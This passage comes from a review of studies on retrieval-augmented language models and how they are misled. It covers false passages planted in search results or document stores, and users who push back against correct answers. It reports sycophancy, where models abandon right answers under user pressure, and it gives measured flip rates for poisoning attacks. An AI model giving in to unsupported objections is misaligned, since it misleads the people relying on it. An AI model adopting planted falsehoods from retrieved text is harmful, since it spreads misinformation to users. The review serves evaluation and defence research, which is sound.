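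The search will not necessarily return passages that support the false premise. An article explaining that nobody should eat glass would match the query about as well as a satirical one. The results depend largely on what people have written. People publish rebuttals of famous myths, but nobody may have corrected a wrong date in the history of a small company. Ravishankara does not report how often the first search returned passages that supported a false premise, so the size of the problem is unknown.

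The proposed remedy, FVA-RAG, searches for evidence against its own draft. It first retrieves passages and drafts an answer in the usual way. A model then writes new queries designed to find refutations of the draft, and the system runs them. For each new passage, a separate classifier estimates the probability *p* that the passage contradicts the draft. The system takes the highest of these:

s = max(p₁, p₂, …)

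If s is at least 0.5, the model rewrites the answer using both sets of passages. Otherwise the draft stands.

Ravishankara tested FVA-RAG on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, using stored web snippets instead of a live search. The comparison systems were versions of Self-RAG and CRAG, earlier methods that check the retrieved passages or whether they support the answer. FVA-RAG answered 79.8 per cent of the questions correctly, against 71.1 for Self-RAG and 71.4 for CRAG. With a second collection that contained more contrary evidence, the figures were 80.1, 72.2 and 73.9 per cent.

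It is less clear what caused the gain than that there was one. The richer collection raised the share of drafts that the system rejected from 24.5 to 29.3 per cent, but added only two correct answers out of 817. On 21 questions about myths and fairy tales, FVA-RAG got eight more right than Self-RAG but rejected only five drafts, so at least three of the eight must have come from drafts that the search for contrary evidence left unchanged. The study did not include the natural comparison, which is ordinary RAG without any checking.

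FVA-RAG can also overturn a correct answer, because one passage from a bad source is enough to reject a draft. On the richer collection, it was right on 124 questions that Self-RAG got wrong and wrong on 60 that Self-RAG got right. GPT-4o also acted as the judge, and neither the code nor the collections are public, so the idea is sensible but still needs an independent test.

### A reliable source against the user

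When a user disputes an answer, the model has to weigh one piece of text in its context against another. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues described earlier, models that changed their answer usually switched to the one supported by a reliable-looking source rather than the one supported by the user. The user supported each wrong answer in one version of the prompt and the source supported it in another, so the plausibility of the answers cannot explain the result.

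The models also followed a source more often when the prompt said it had answered a higher share of earlier questions correctly. That is reasonable if the description is accurate. But the sources in these prompts were only assertions with labels such as "expert" or "textbook", with no passage to read. The experiment therefore shows the influence of apparent reliability more than that of good evidence.

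In most of the models, a user who merely reported that a lookup tool had returned an answer was nearly as persuasive as the tool itself. A user who says "I checked, and the database lists Hitchcock" may therefore cancel much of the advantage of a real lookup.

Claiming to have evidence does not always help a user get a model to give in, though. *Why LLMs Give In*, a 2026 study of medical sycophancy, found that citing several fake sources, rather than none, raised the rate at which models gave in from 1.99 to 3.08 per cent in single exchanges. In conversations of several turns, it lowered the rate from 8.69 to 5.67 per cent.

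Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models were just trying to please the user. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, which supports their view that the model treats the objection as information. If they are right, better information is a plausible remedy.

### Resisting users without ignoring corrections

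Sycophancy can be hard to remove safely. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models to resist the user's opinion, the models also became less willing to follow reliable sources, even though the instructions didn't mention sources. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87) across four frontier models.

They then looked for a shared cause inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model they collected 512 replies that gave in to an unsupported user. They estimated how much each weight *w* contributed to these replies with the formula

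−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ rises as a reply becomes less likely, and the formula approximates how much ℓ would change if the weight were zero. They left alone the weights that mattered for ordinary answers and set 1,000 of the highest-scoring others to zero, about one weight in ten million.

The altered models gave in to users less often, even on new questions and with new wordings, and their general abilities hardly changed. But they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools when their first answer was wrong. Since no such corrections were used to choose the weights, this is good evidence that the two behaviours share some mechanisms. The overlap is only partial. When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, whereas repeating the original selection with different examples gave an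 overlap of 70 to 85 per cent.

This is a serious drawback for a system with retrieval, because a model that ignores the user may ignore the retrieved passage too. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and were then told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could reply freely before giving a final answer, but the length of the reply varied. The table shows results for one of them, Qwen3-4B.

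| Questions | Maximum reply (tokens) | Right answers abandoned (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 96 | 3.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,024 | 3.6 | 49.6 | +3.9 |

With more room, the model gave up more right answers on MMLU than before, but it also corrected far more wrong ones, so the same objection that had looked harmless or slightly damaging became useful.

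The model's internal states are consistent with this. Lee trained a simple classifier to read those states and predict when a model would correct a wrong answer. With short replies, the same classifier also helped to predict when the model would abandon a right answer, which suggests that a single tendency to change answers may lie behind both. With long replies, adding the classifier to the model's initial confidence did not improve the prediction.

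An objection still lowers accuracy if the model was usually right to begin with. Flips and repairs cancel out when the model's initial accuracy equals the repair rate divided by the sum of the flip and repair rates. OLMo-2-7B, another of the four models, started above that break-even point on the science questions (76.6 against 74.2 per cent) and lost 1.2 points, although so small a loss could be due to chance.

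The results do not show how to remove sycophancy while keeping corrections. When Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal states to make it hold its position, it stopped abandoning right answers but also stopped making nearly all its corrections. The model could not reason before answering in that test, and the only adjustment tried with free-form replies, on OLMo-2-7B, worked no better than a random one. No model had more than 8 billion parameters, and none of the objections contained evidence.

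Structured reasoning may help where a plain instruction fails. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked six models contested yes-or-no questions and added a remark such as "It is certainly the case" or its opposite. They measured the remark's influence as

S = log₁₀ [P(yes | remark favours yes) ÷ P(yes | remark favours no)]

A score of 0 means no influence, and a score of 1 means "yes" was ten times as likely after the favourable remark. Telling models not to be sycophantic sometimes backfired, and made Llama 4 Scout agree more. The researchers then gave the models worked examples in which the answerer considers what it would reply if the user had suggested the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6's score under the most confident remarks fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model they tested with added evidence, still responded to that evidence.

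The plain instruction allowed only a one-word answer, while the worked examples led the model through five steps, so some of the benefit may come from having room to reason, as in Lee's experiment, rather than from considering the opposite. The questions also have no agreed answers, which means the scores measure influence rather than accuracy.

### Repeated objections

A single objection is an easy test of whether a model will keep a correct answer. In one conversation recorded in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), a model correctly denied that swimming straight after a meal causes dangerous cramps. It kept this answer through three rounds of objections, then gave in on the fifth turn.

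*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of decline in older models without retrieval. When the user repeatedly criticised its answers to hard exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 29.3 per cent after one objection to 6.0 per cent after three and 5.1 per cent after seven. Telling the model to be sceptical of the user made almost no difference (5.6 per cent after seven objections).

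*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) comes closest to testing evidence under such pressure. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer with growing insistence over several turns, then stopped. Seven open models of up to 14 billion parameters each took 500 questions from two benchmarks, giving 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

The experiment compared ways to undo the damage the argument caused. A combination counted as fully recovered only if its accuracy and the probabilities it gave to the answers returned almost to their levels before the argument. Having the user withdraw the claim, telling the model to ignore it, and asking the model to check itself each led to full recovery in only two or three of the 14 combinations. A neutral summary of the conversation did so in 11, and deleting the argument from the context did so in all 14.

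Adding trusted evidence while leaving the whole argument in place raised average accuracy from 36.8 to 92.9 per cent and cut the share of answers that followed the user's wrong suggestion from 41.2 to 4.3 per cent. This shows that a long argument need not stop a model from using a good source. However, Shnaidman took the evidence from the benchmarks, so it was always relevant and correct, and added it after the user had stopped arguing. A real search would often return weaker evidence, and a real user could dispute it.

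The most direct test would put a model through the same series of objections with and without retrieval. No known study has done this, so the claim that retrieval protects a correct answer from a persistent user is an inference from experiments that each leave out part of the situation.

Such a test would have to specify when the system searches. If it searches only once, the good passage stays near the start of the context while the user's objections accumulate after it. If it searches again after every objection and includes the conversation in the query, the query will contain "It was Hitchcock" and may retrieve more text that supports the user's claim. A third version could search again using only the original question. The test would also need some users who are right, so that it measured how often the system corrects a wrong answer as well as how often it abandons a right one.

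## What happens when the retrieved text is wrong?

A search for the director of *2001* might return a film blog that credits Alfred Hitchcock. A model that would have named Stanley Kubrick without the search then has a reason to change its answer. In the health study described earlier, GPT-5 was right less than half the time when it received a harmful document, although that study had only a few dozen questions. Experiments from 2026 cover many more questions and models, and the share of right answers lost ranges from a few per cent to more than 70 per cent. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they told the model to do with the passages.

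### Which answers to count

Accuracy alone can hide damage because repairs offset flips, as the ten-question example showed. The flip rate excludes questions the model already got wrong, so gaps in the model's knowledge cannot inflate it.

A study that reports only accuracy still sets a lower limit on the flip rate. If accuracy goes from a closed-book to A with false text, the earlier formula gives A = a(1 − F) + (1 − a)R. The repair rate R cannot be negative, so the flip rate F must satisfy

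F ≥ 1 − A/a

A fall from 60 to 45 per cent, for example, means that at least 25 per cent of the right answers flipped.

A model that had the right answer may switch to the planted falsehood, make some other error, or refuse with a reply such as "not enough information". Most users would prefer the refusal. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts only the cases in which the model adopts the planted answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) counts every right answer that is lost, including those replaced by refusals. It also starts from answers that were right when the model had clean passages, rather than answers that were right closed-book. Two apparent flip rates may therefore measure quite different things.

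### Early experiments with planted errors

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, traces this line of research to a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, who replaced the names in passages with other names. The models of the time still mostly answered from what they had learned in training. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024), Xie, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to crude substitutions, and report that models readily followed a contrary passage when it was coherent and convincing.

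*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied how far the supplied text departed from the model's own answer. Models could follow wrong evidence when their own knowledge was weak, and even strong models sometimes did. The models in both 2024 studies are now out of date, but later researchers have kept the basic method of changing a fact in an otherwise ordinary passage and checking whether the answer changes to match.

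### One altered statement

Zhou and colleagues gave fifteen systems a question and a passage that contained the right answer, then changed one statement so that the passage supported a wrong answer of the same kind. In one case, the right answer was the game *Tomb Raider* and the altered passage supported *Uncharted*. Six annotators checked 1,000 of the altered passages, and 88 per cent met all the criteria, which included being fluent and actually supporting the false answer.

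Each system answered under two different instructions: to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they appeared mistaken, or to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The table shows how often the planted answer replaced a correct closed-book answer on TriviaQA, averaged over three positions of the altered statement in the passage.

| System | Told to trust the documents (%) | Told to prefer its own knowledge (%) |
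|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 10.4 |
| Average of seven large models used through an API | 21.9 | 9.8 |
| Average of four open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) | 37.0 | 24.5 |
| Average of four search agents | 48.0 | 37.6 |

The instruction to trust the documents raised the rate for every system, and more than doubled it for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's results were nearly the same on English medical exam questions, at 21.4 per cent with this instruction and 9.8 per cent with the other. The search agents did worst under both instructions. Their developers had trained them through reinforcement learning to answer from search results, which may have taught them to rely on whatever they are given. This comparison can't confirm that, because the search agents differ from the other systems in too many other ways.

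In a separate audit of 500 questions, Zhou and colleagues found that telling compressed versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B to trust their documents made them easier to mislead, with no measurable gain in corrections. When the passages contained a planted wrong answer, the instruction raised the share of right answers abandoned for it from 50.5 to 64.5 per cent for Llama and from 54.2 to 63.8 per cent for Qwen. With clean passages, both models corrected between 70 and 73 per cent of their wrong answers under either instruction.

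Both models adopted the planted answer about twice as often in the audit as in the main test. The audit used different questions and moved the whole passage instead of the statement within it, and Zhou and colleagues report the two sets of results separately. The flip rate evidently depends on the questions and passages as well as the model, so a figure such as "20 per cent for GPT-5.6" cannot be assumed to hold for another system's documents.

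### When the model may use only the passages

Many RAG systems forbid the model to use anything but the retrieved passages. Fasolino studied one built on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had instructions to answer only from the passages and to reply "Not enough information" if they fell short. Each search retrieved three passages, and a program then altered as many as all three by replacing a name, changing a number or inserting a "not".

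| Passages altered | Right answers lost (%) | Answers that repeated the false detail (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 72.0 | 15.2 | 62.9 |

The second column covers answers that were right with clean passages, and the last two cover all runs. When all three passages were altered, only about 15 per cent of answers repeated a falsehood, so the 72 per cent does not measure how often the model did so. Refusals account for much of the rest. The estimate is also rough, because the test had only 37 distinct questions, and the 95 per cent interval for three altered passages runs from 51.5 to 92 per cent.

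The model sometimes repeated false details from the passage even when it refused to answer. Of the answers that repeated a false detail, 57.6 per cent also described the context as insufficient. The model repeated about 15 per cent of the false names and numbers but only about 1 per cent of the inserted negations, although the automatic scoring probably missed some repeated negations.

Two control tests show that the instruction kept the model from using its own knowledge. With no passages and permission to use what it knew, the model answered 83.7 per cent of the questions correctly, against 77.6 per cent with clean retrieved passages. For example, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team without passages, but replied "Not enough information" when the search missed that fact. When given three true passages on other subjects, it refused to answer in all 147 runs.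 The model therefore could not use its own correct answer to counter a false passage.

Setiawan asked whether explicitly inviting small models to abstain would protect them from false passages. The study used three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and 532 questions for which a program could cleanly substitute a false answer in a passage. In one passage about a singer, the program changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer". The models received the altered passage along with four others that did not contain the answer.

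The prompt asked models to abstain if the context lacked enough information. When no passage contained an answer, they answered at most 1 per cent of the questions. When the altered passage was present, they answered 41.6 per cent on average, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 74.3 per cent of the questions from Natural Questions. A fluent false passage does supply enough information for an answer.

Across the five abstention methods that Setiawan compared, the models gave 2,350 answers with the altered passage in the context. Of these, 59.6 per cent repeated the planted name and only 4.3 per cent were right. The models' closed-book accuracy on these questions was just 12 per cent, so they had little correct knowledge for the passage to overturn. Across all runs, including refusals, the models repeated the planted name in about 18 per cent and gave the right one in about 1 per cent.

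The models abstained more often on HotpotQA, where a question requires several facts, than on Natural Questions (81.7 against 52.4 per cent). Setiawan suggests that changing one name often breaks the chain of facts, and the model may detect the inconsistency. If so, a false passage is hardest to detect when the question needs only one fact, as the film question does.

### Four kinds of damage

Some errors in a document are irrelevant to the question. Yang, Ma and Du (2026) compared four kinds of damage in their benchmark *RAGSTRESS*, which is separate from Zhou and colleagues' *RAG-Stress*. They used a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, to rewrite questions from the MMLU exam benchmark as short reference articles that stated the right answer, and then to produce damaged copies at three levels of severity.

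In the first kind, a wrong answer replaced the right one in the article. The second introduced a contradiction by asserting a wrong answer. The third contained mistyped numbers but kept the right answer's label, and the fourth replaced content with filler on the same topic. Five models answered 700 multiple-choice questions with five retrieved documents each. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over severity levels. The last column applies the lower limit above to the articles with a wrong answer.

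| Model | No documents | Wrong answer | Contradiction | Mistyped numbers | Filler | All versions mixed | Lowest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 92.2 | 98.2 | 82.4 | 40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 91.3 | 35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 92.5 | 99.0 | 81.6 | 64 |
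| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 88.6 | 94.0 | 74.7 | 36 |

With clean documents, all five models scored between 98.6 and 100 per cent, so testing on those alone would have shown almost no difference between them. They differed widely when the articles contained a wrong answer. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly closed-book than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but these articles made it lose at least 64 per cent of its right answers, whereas Opus may have lost as few as 5 per cent. How much a model knows is therefore a poor guide to how well it will keep its right answers when the retrieved text is wrong.

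Yang and colleagues found that moderate contradictions did more harm than obvious or subtle ones in four of the five models. Sonnet 4, for example, scored 41.1 per cent with moderate contradictions and about 56 per cent with the other two kinds. But nobody checked the severity levels by hand, so the "moderate" articles may have been the most convincing ones that Claude 3 Haiku wrote.

The results for filler are weak evidence that irrelevant text is generally harmless. Llama's accuracy rose from 42.3 per cent with no documents to 94.0 per cent with filler, which could hardly have happened unless many of the filler articles still revealed the answer. In Fasolino's stricter system, irrelevant text prevented the model from answering at all.

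The benchmark is artificial in other ways. Real documents rarely restate an exam question and its answer, and the models had probably seen many MMLU questions in training. A single model wrote all the errors, and two of the models tested belong to the Claude family. The ranking of the models under wrong answers is more useful than the exact percentages.

### When the passages disagree

A real search often returns true and false passages together. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B three passages, of which zero to three were false, on each of 100 questions about common misconceptions. The prompt told the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The table shows the share of correct closed-book answers that became wrong when the models were given the passages.

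| False passages out of three | GPT-4o (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 41.9 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Surprisingly, GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 right answers even when none of the passages was deliberately false (first row). It lost 42 when all three were, so falsehood explains only a third of those 42 losses. An automatic search chose the clean passages from Wikipedia and a program cut them to three or four sentences, so some may not have contained the answer. Yigit-Sert also marked as wrong any reply that failed to state the correct fact, and did not repeat the closed-book questions to see how many answers would have changed anyway.

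Both this study and Fasolino's found more damage when there were more false passages, but neither shows that repetition itself does harm, because each added false passage replaced a true one. The experiment by Fastowski and Kasneci described earlier is better evidence on that point, because ten copies of one false statement did far more harm than a single copy, and the extra copies didn't replace anything.

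Agreement between sources often deserves weight, but it is weaker evidence when the sources copied one another. Suppose that five independent sources are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, that all the wrong ones make the same mistake, and that a model follows the majority. The model will be wrong only 5.8 per cent of the time. But if four of the sources copied the fifth, they are either all right or all wrong, and the model will be wrong 20 per cent of the time. Five pages on the film may repeat one old mistake about Hitchcock, and it may be impossible to tell from their text alone where they got it.

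In the mixed condition of Yang and colleagues' benchmark, accuracy stayed between 74.7 and 95.0 per cent although about 79 per cent of the retrieved documents were damaged. Half of the damaged versions contained only mistyped numbers or filler, and most of these apparently still pointed to the right answer. Passages supporting the right answer were therefore probably in the majority, so the result probably does not show that models cope well when false passages outnumber true ones.

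Position also matters, though less consistently. In the main test by Zhou and colleagues, systems adopted the false answer most often when it came at the end of its passage. When told to trust the documents, they adopted it 37.0 per cent of the time in that position, compared with 31.4 per cent at the beginning and 30.3 per cent in the middle. GPT-5.6's rate hardly changed with position, staying between 19.9 and 20.7 per cent. In the audit of two small models, moving the whole false passage from first to last place reduced the number of right answers by another 6 to 8 per cent when the models were allowed to prefer their own knowledge.

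### Misinformation on the open web

Real misinformation can be harder to deal with than one substituted name in an otherwise sound passage, because it may be selective or one-sided without containing an obvious false statement. *RAGuard* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) takes its misleading passages from Reddit. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of the results, such passages can lower a model's accuracy below what it achieves without retrieval.

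A search agent might do better, since it can look for a second source. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested this on four invented webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. The people and events were fictional, and they removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. In half the runs, they placed one plausible false article at the top of the first search results.

The false article reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent, and three older OpenAI models, o3, o1 and GPT-4o, had similar drops. The agents could search and read up to 100 times, and several true articles contradicted the false one. But the agents rarely searched further when sources disagreed, and they remained confident in their wrong answers. Shah and Ozgur also had people attempt the task, and they take the results to confirm that the true articles contained enough information.

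GPT-5 could answer almost none of the questions without searching, so nearly all of its 65 per cent came from the search, and one false article cancelled about 70 per cent of that gain. These errors are not flips, because GPT-5 did not have the right answer beforehand.

The study compared results with a false article in first place to results without that article, so it does not separate the effect of the article's rank from that of its content. No single true article contained a complete answer. If the false one appeared to contain one, the agent would not have needed to combine sources, which could explain part of the article's influence.

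In *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, Havaldar and Santus (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, about 2,135 companies on 15 stock indices. They made misleading passages by taking a description of another company and changing the name. Apple, for example, became a pharmaceutical corporation headquartered in New Brunswick, New Jersey.

Accuracy fell substantially with these incorrect passages, in some cases below the closed-book level, even though the prompt only told the models to use the context "if helpful". Larger models were generally less affected, but all were affected to some degree. Correct passages raised accuracy everywhere but did not close the gap between well-documented markets, such as the United States, and less well-documented ones. Retrieval therefore did least to even out the models' knowledge in the markets where users would have most reason to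 rely on it.

### How much bad evidence can retrieval stand?

Whether retrieval improves accuracy overall depends on how often it brings misleading evidence. The following calculation is only an illustration. Let a be closed-book accuracy and m the share of questions for which the search returns misleading evidence. Good evidence repairs a share r of the wrong answers, and misleading evidence flips a share f of the right ones. Then

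gain from good evidence = (1 − m)(1 − a)r

loss from misleading evidence = m × a × f

The gain is larger than the loss only if

m < (1 − a)r ÷ [(1 − a)r + af]

Zhou and colleagues' audit suggests rough values for small models. Under the instruction that let the models prefer their own knowledge, r was a little over 0.7 and f a little over 0.5. For a model that is right 80 per cent of the time closed-book, r = 0.7 and f = 0.5 give a limit of 26 per cent. At that limit, 740 of 1,000 questions would come with good evidence, which would repair about 104 of 148 wrong answers. The other 260 would come with misleading evidence, which would flip 104 of 208 right answers, so accuracy would stay at about 80 per cent.

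The next table shows how the limit changes with the flip rate when r stays at 0.7. Flip rates of 8 and 20 per cent are close to those of GPT-5.6 under the two instructions, but the model's repair rate is unknown.

| Closed-book accuracy | Limit if f = 8% | Limit if f = 20% | Limit if f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 70% | 48% |
| 80% | 69% | 47% | 26% |
| 95% | 32% | 16% | 7% |

If a model that is right 95 per cent of the time is easily misled, retrieval lowers its accuracy once the search returns misleading evidence for about one question in fourteen. That threshold is more than four times as high if the model is as hard to mislead as GPT-5.6 was under the more cautious instruction.

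In practice, m is harder to determine. Setiawan cites an estimate that roughly 25 per cent of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. A conflicting set of passages usually includes the right answer, so it should mislead less often than an entirely false one. The 25 per cent figure is therefore not directly comparable with the limits in the table.

The formula also assumes that misleading evidence is equally common whether or not the model would have answered correctly without it. The limit is higher if false text is concentrated on obscure subjects, because the model would have been wrong about those anyway, and lower if it is concentrated on popular myths that the model has learned to reject. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious and counts a refusal as a wrong answer, although a medical service might reasonably prefer a refusal.

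The most doubtful assumption is that good evidence never spoils a right answer. Suppose that it flips a share g of them. The gain from good evidence then shrinks to (1 − m)[(1 − a)r − ag], and the limit becomes

m < [(1 − a)r − ag] ÷ [(1 − a)r − ag + af]

With a = 0.95, r = 0.7 and f = 0.5, a g of only 2 per cent lowers the limit from 7 to 3 per cent. If g exceeds 3.7 per cent, retrieval reduces accuracy even when the store contains nothing false. At a = 0.8, g must exceed 17.5 per cent for this to happen.

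Yigit-Sert's clean passages turned 37.8 per cent of GPT-4o's right answers wrong, far more than either earlier figure. Fasolino's system was also less accurate with clean passages than with none. In both cases the retrieved text was often incomplete, so a search that misses the answer can do the same kind of harm as one that finds a false answer.

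## How can a system decide when to trust retrieved text?

A system that retrieves one page crediting Kubrick with *2001* and another crediting Hitchcock has no label showing which is right. It can compare the pages with each other or with the answer the model gives without retrieval, and its developers can instruct or train the model to be more careful. All of these defences have helped in some tests, but each fails in particular cases.

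### Telling the model to be sceptical

The easiest defence is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested a sentence that told models to use their own judgement if the passages seemed wrong or misleading. For each question from Natural Questions, they planted five false passages in a store of Wikipedia text and let the system fetch ten passages. In the table, Contriever and DPR are two programs for finding passages, and F1 is a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall.

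| Model | Contriever, neutral prompt | Contriever, sceptical prompt | DPR, neutral prompt | DPR, sceptical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 75.9 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 88.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7 | 83.0 | 75.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4 | 44.9 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 53.2 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 63.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.8 | 39.2 | 51.3 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24.7 | 28.1 | 41.9 | 45.2 |

With Contriever, the instruction raised GPT-4's score by 25 points but did little for GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. Those two models gained far more from switching the search program from Contriever to DPR, because DPR was less likely to retrieve the planted passages. The instruction did no significant harm when the passages were good. Even with the instruction, models did worse with false passages than with no passages.

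Newer models can also respond to such instructions, as GPT-5.6 did in the test by Zhou and colleagues. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested a similar warning on five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with much worse results. Qwen2.5-14B answered 92.8 per cent of one set of questions correctly with no passage in the prompt, but only 36.0 per cent when a false passage was added. Across all five models and three sets of questions with false passages, 57.9 per cent of the answers repeated the falsehood and only 25.8 per cent were right.

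The models could often have answered correctly without the passage, and the prompt included a warning, but their answers still followed the passage. An instruction is only more text in the model's input, so it gives the developer no direct control over how strongly a passage affects each word of the answer. Jin and colleagues try to add this control with a method described below.

A prompt can also ask the model to say when the passages lack an answer. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, tested this on questions whose top five passages did not contain the right answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini replied "unanswerable" to 44 per cent of them and gave a wrong answer to 54 per cent. Google's small Gemma model replied "unanswerable" to 52 per cent, but also to 29 per cent of the questions that the passages did answer. Setiawan found that even models that abstain reliably may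 answer when a false passage is present.

### Training on irrelevant passages

When asked who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*, Llama-2-13B correctly answered Steve Burton. It answered incorrectly when the search returned a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who had played a character named Cooper. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) consider such mistakes unsurprising because the model's training had not included retrieved passages.

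They therefore supplied that training. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and attached a passage to each. The passage was equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result or one fetched for a different question. They trained the model to give the right answer in every case, so it had to learn to use the good passages and ignore the others. The training took no more than a few hours.

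Given the top search result, the trained model answered 45.7 per cent of the Natural Questions test questions exactly right, compared with at most 42.4 per cent for an untrained model five times its size. Given random passages, it did about as well as a model trained and tested without retrieval, while the untrained 13-billion-parameter model lost more than 10 points on average. A model trained only on top results did almost as well when the passages were good but scored 3.2 points lower when they were random, so the irrelevant examples seem to have taught the model which passages to ignore.

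For models that developers cannot train, Yoran and colleagues tried a filter. A small separate model checks whether the proposed answer follows from the retrieved passage, a relation known as entailment. If the answer does not follow, the system uses the closed-book answer instead. With this filter, retrieval did not lower accuracy on any of their five question sets, but the filter also rejected some useful passages, which lost part of retrieval's benefit.

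Neither method addresses false text directly. A page that credits Hitchcock with *2001* is relevant to the question, and the answer "Hitchcock" follows from it, so the filter would accept the error. The training examples did not include deliberately false passages either.

Later methods extend this training. According to Su and colleagues, InstructRAG teaches a model to handle misleading passages using explanations the model wrote itself. Stable-RAG, described earlier, also trains a model to admit when it cannot answer. But training may make a model too trusting, which is one possible reason search agents were the easiest systems to mislead in the test by Zhou and colleagues.

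### Weighing the passage against the closed-book answer

If a model knows the right answer without retrieval, a system can use that answer to check the retrieved passages. Astute RAG, a method from 2024, has the model write down what it already knows and compare this with the retrieved text before answering, which takes several calls to the model. Jin and colleagues' Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD) makes the comparison token by token as the model writes.

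IGD runs the same model on several prompts at once. The user prompt is the ordinary RAG prompt, with the question, passages and instructions. The context prompt contains the most relevant snippet and an instruction to follow it. The memory prompt contains no passages, and IGD averages over three versions of it to reduce the effect of wording.

Before writing its reply, the model generates one short trial answer from the context prompt and another from the memory prompt. IGD adopts the memory answer outright if the three memory versions largely agree, the memory prompt makes that answer at least three times as likely as the passage's answer (averaged over tokens), and the user prompt does not favour the passage's answer.

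In all other cases, IGD adjusts the probability of each candidate token v:

p_final(v) ∝ p_user(v) × [p_context(v) ÷ p_memory(v)]^λ

The ∝ sign means the program then rescales the results to add up to 1. If λ is zero, the probabilities stay as they were in the user prompt. A positive λ moves the answer towards the passage, and a negative one moves it towards the model's memory.

Suppose that a false passage has led the user prompt to give "Hitchcock" a probability of 60 per cent and "Kubrick" 40 per cent. The context prompt gives them 90 and 10 per cent, and the memory prompt gives them 10 and 90. With λ = −0.5, the calculation is

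Hitchcock: 0.6 × 9^(−0.5) = 0.2

Kubrick: 0.4 × (1/9)^(−0.5) = 1.2

After rescaling, "Kubrick" has a probability of 86 per cent.

The value of λ depends on how much the context and memory prompts disagree, how confident each is, and what the user asked for. If the prompts nearly agree, λ is zero. When the user wants the factually correct answer, IGD starts with odds of 3 to 7 in favour of the passage and multiplies them by the ratio of the two confidences. It favours the passage only if the context prompt is more than 2.3 times as confident as the memory prompt. When the user asks the model to follow the document, the starting odds are 9 to 1. IGD then shrinks the correction if the source it favours looks unreliable, for example because the three memory versions disagree.

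The next table shows the percentage of correct answers when the user asked for the truth. Each figure averages three question sets, and ordinary RAG received the same sceptical instruction as IGD.

| Model | Good passages: ordinary RAG | Good passages: IGD | False passages: closed-book answer | False passages: ordinary RAG | False passages: IGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7 | 82.3 | 70.3 | 17.3 | 65.7 |
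| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.2 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 73.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.3 | 77.3 | 61.1 | 32.5 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.7 | 79.7 | 66.6 | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.9 | 69.1 | 60.3 | 13.4 | 42.6 |

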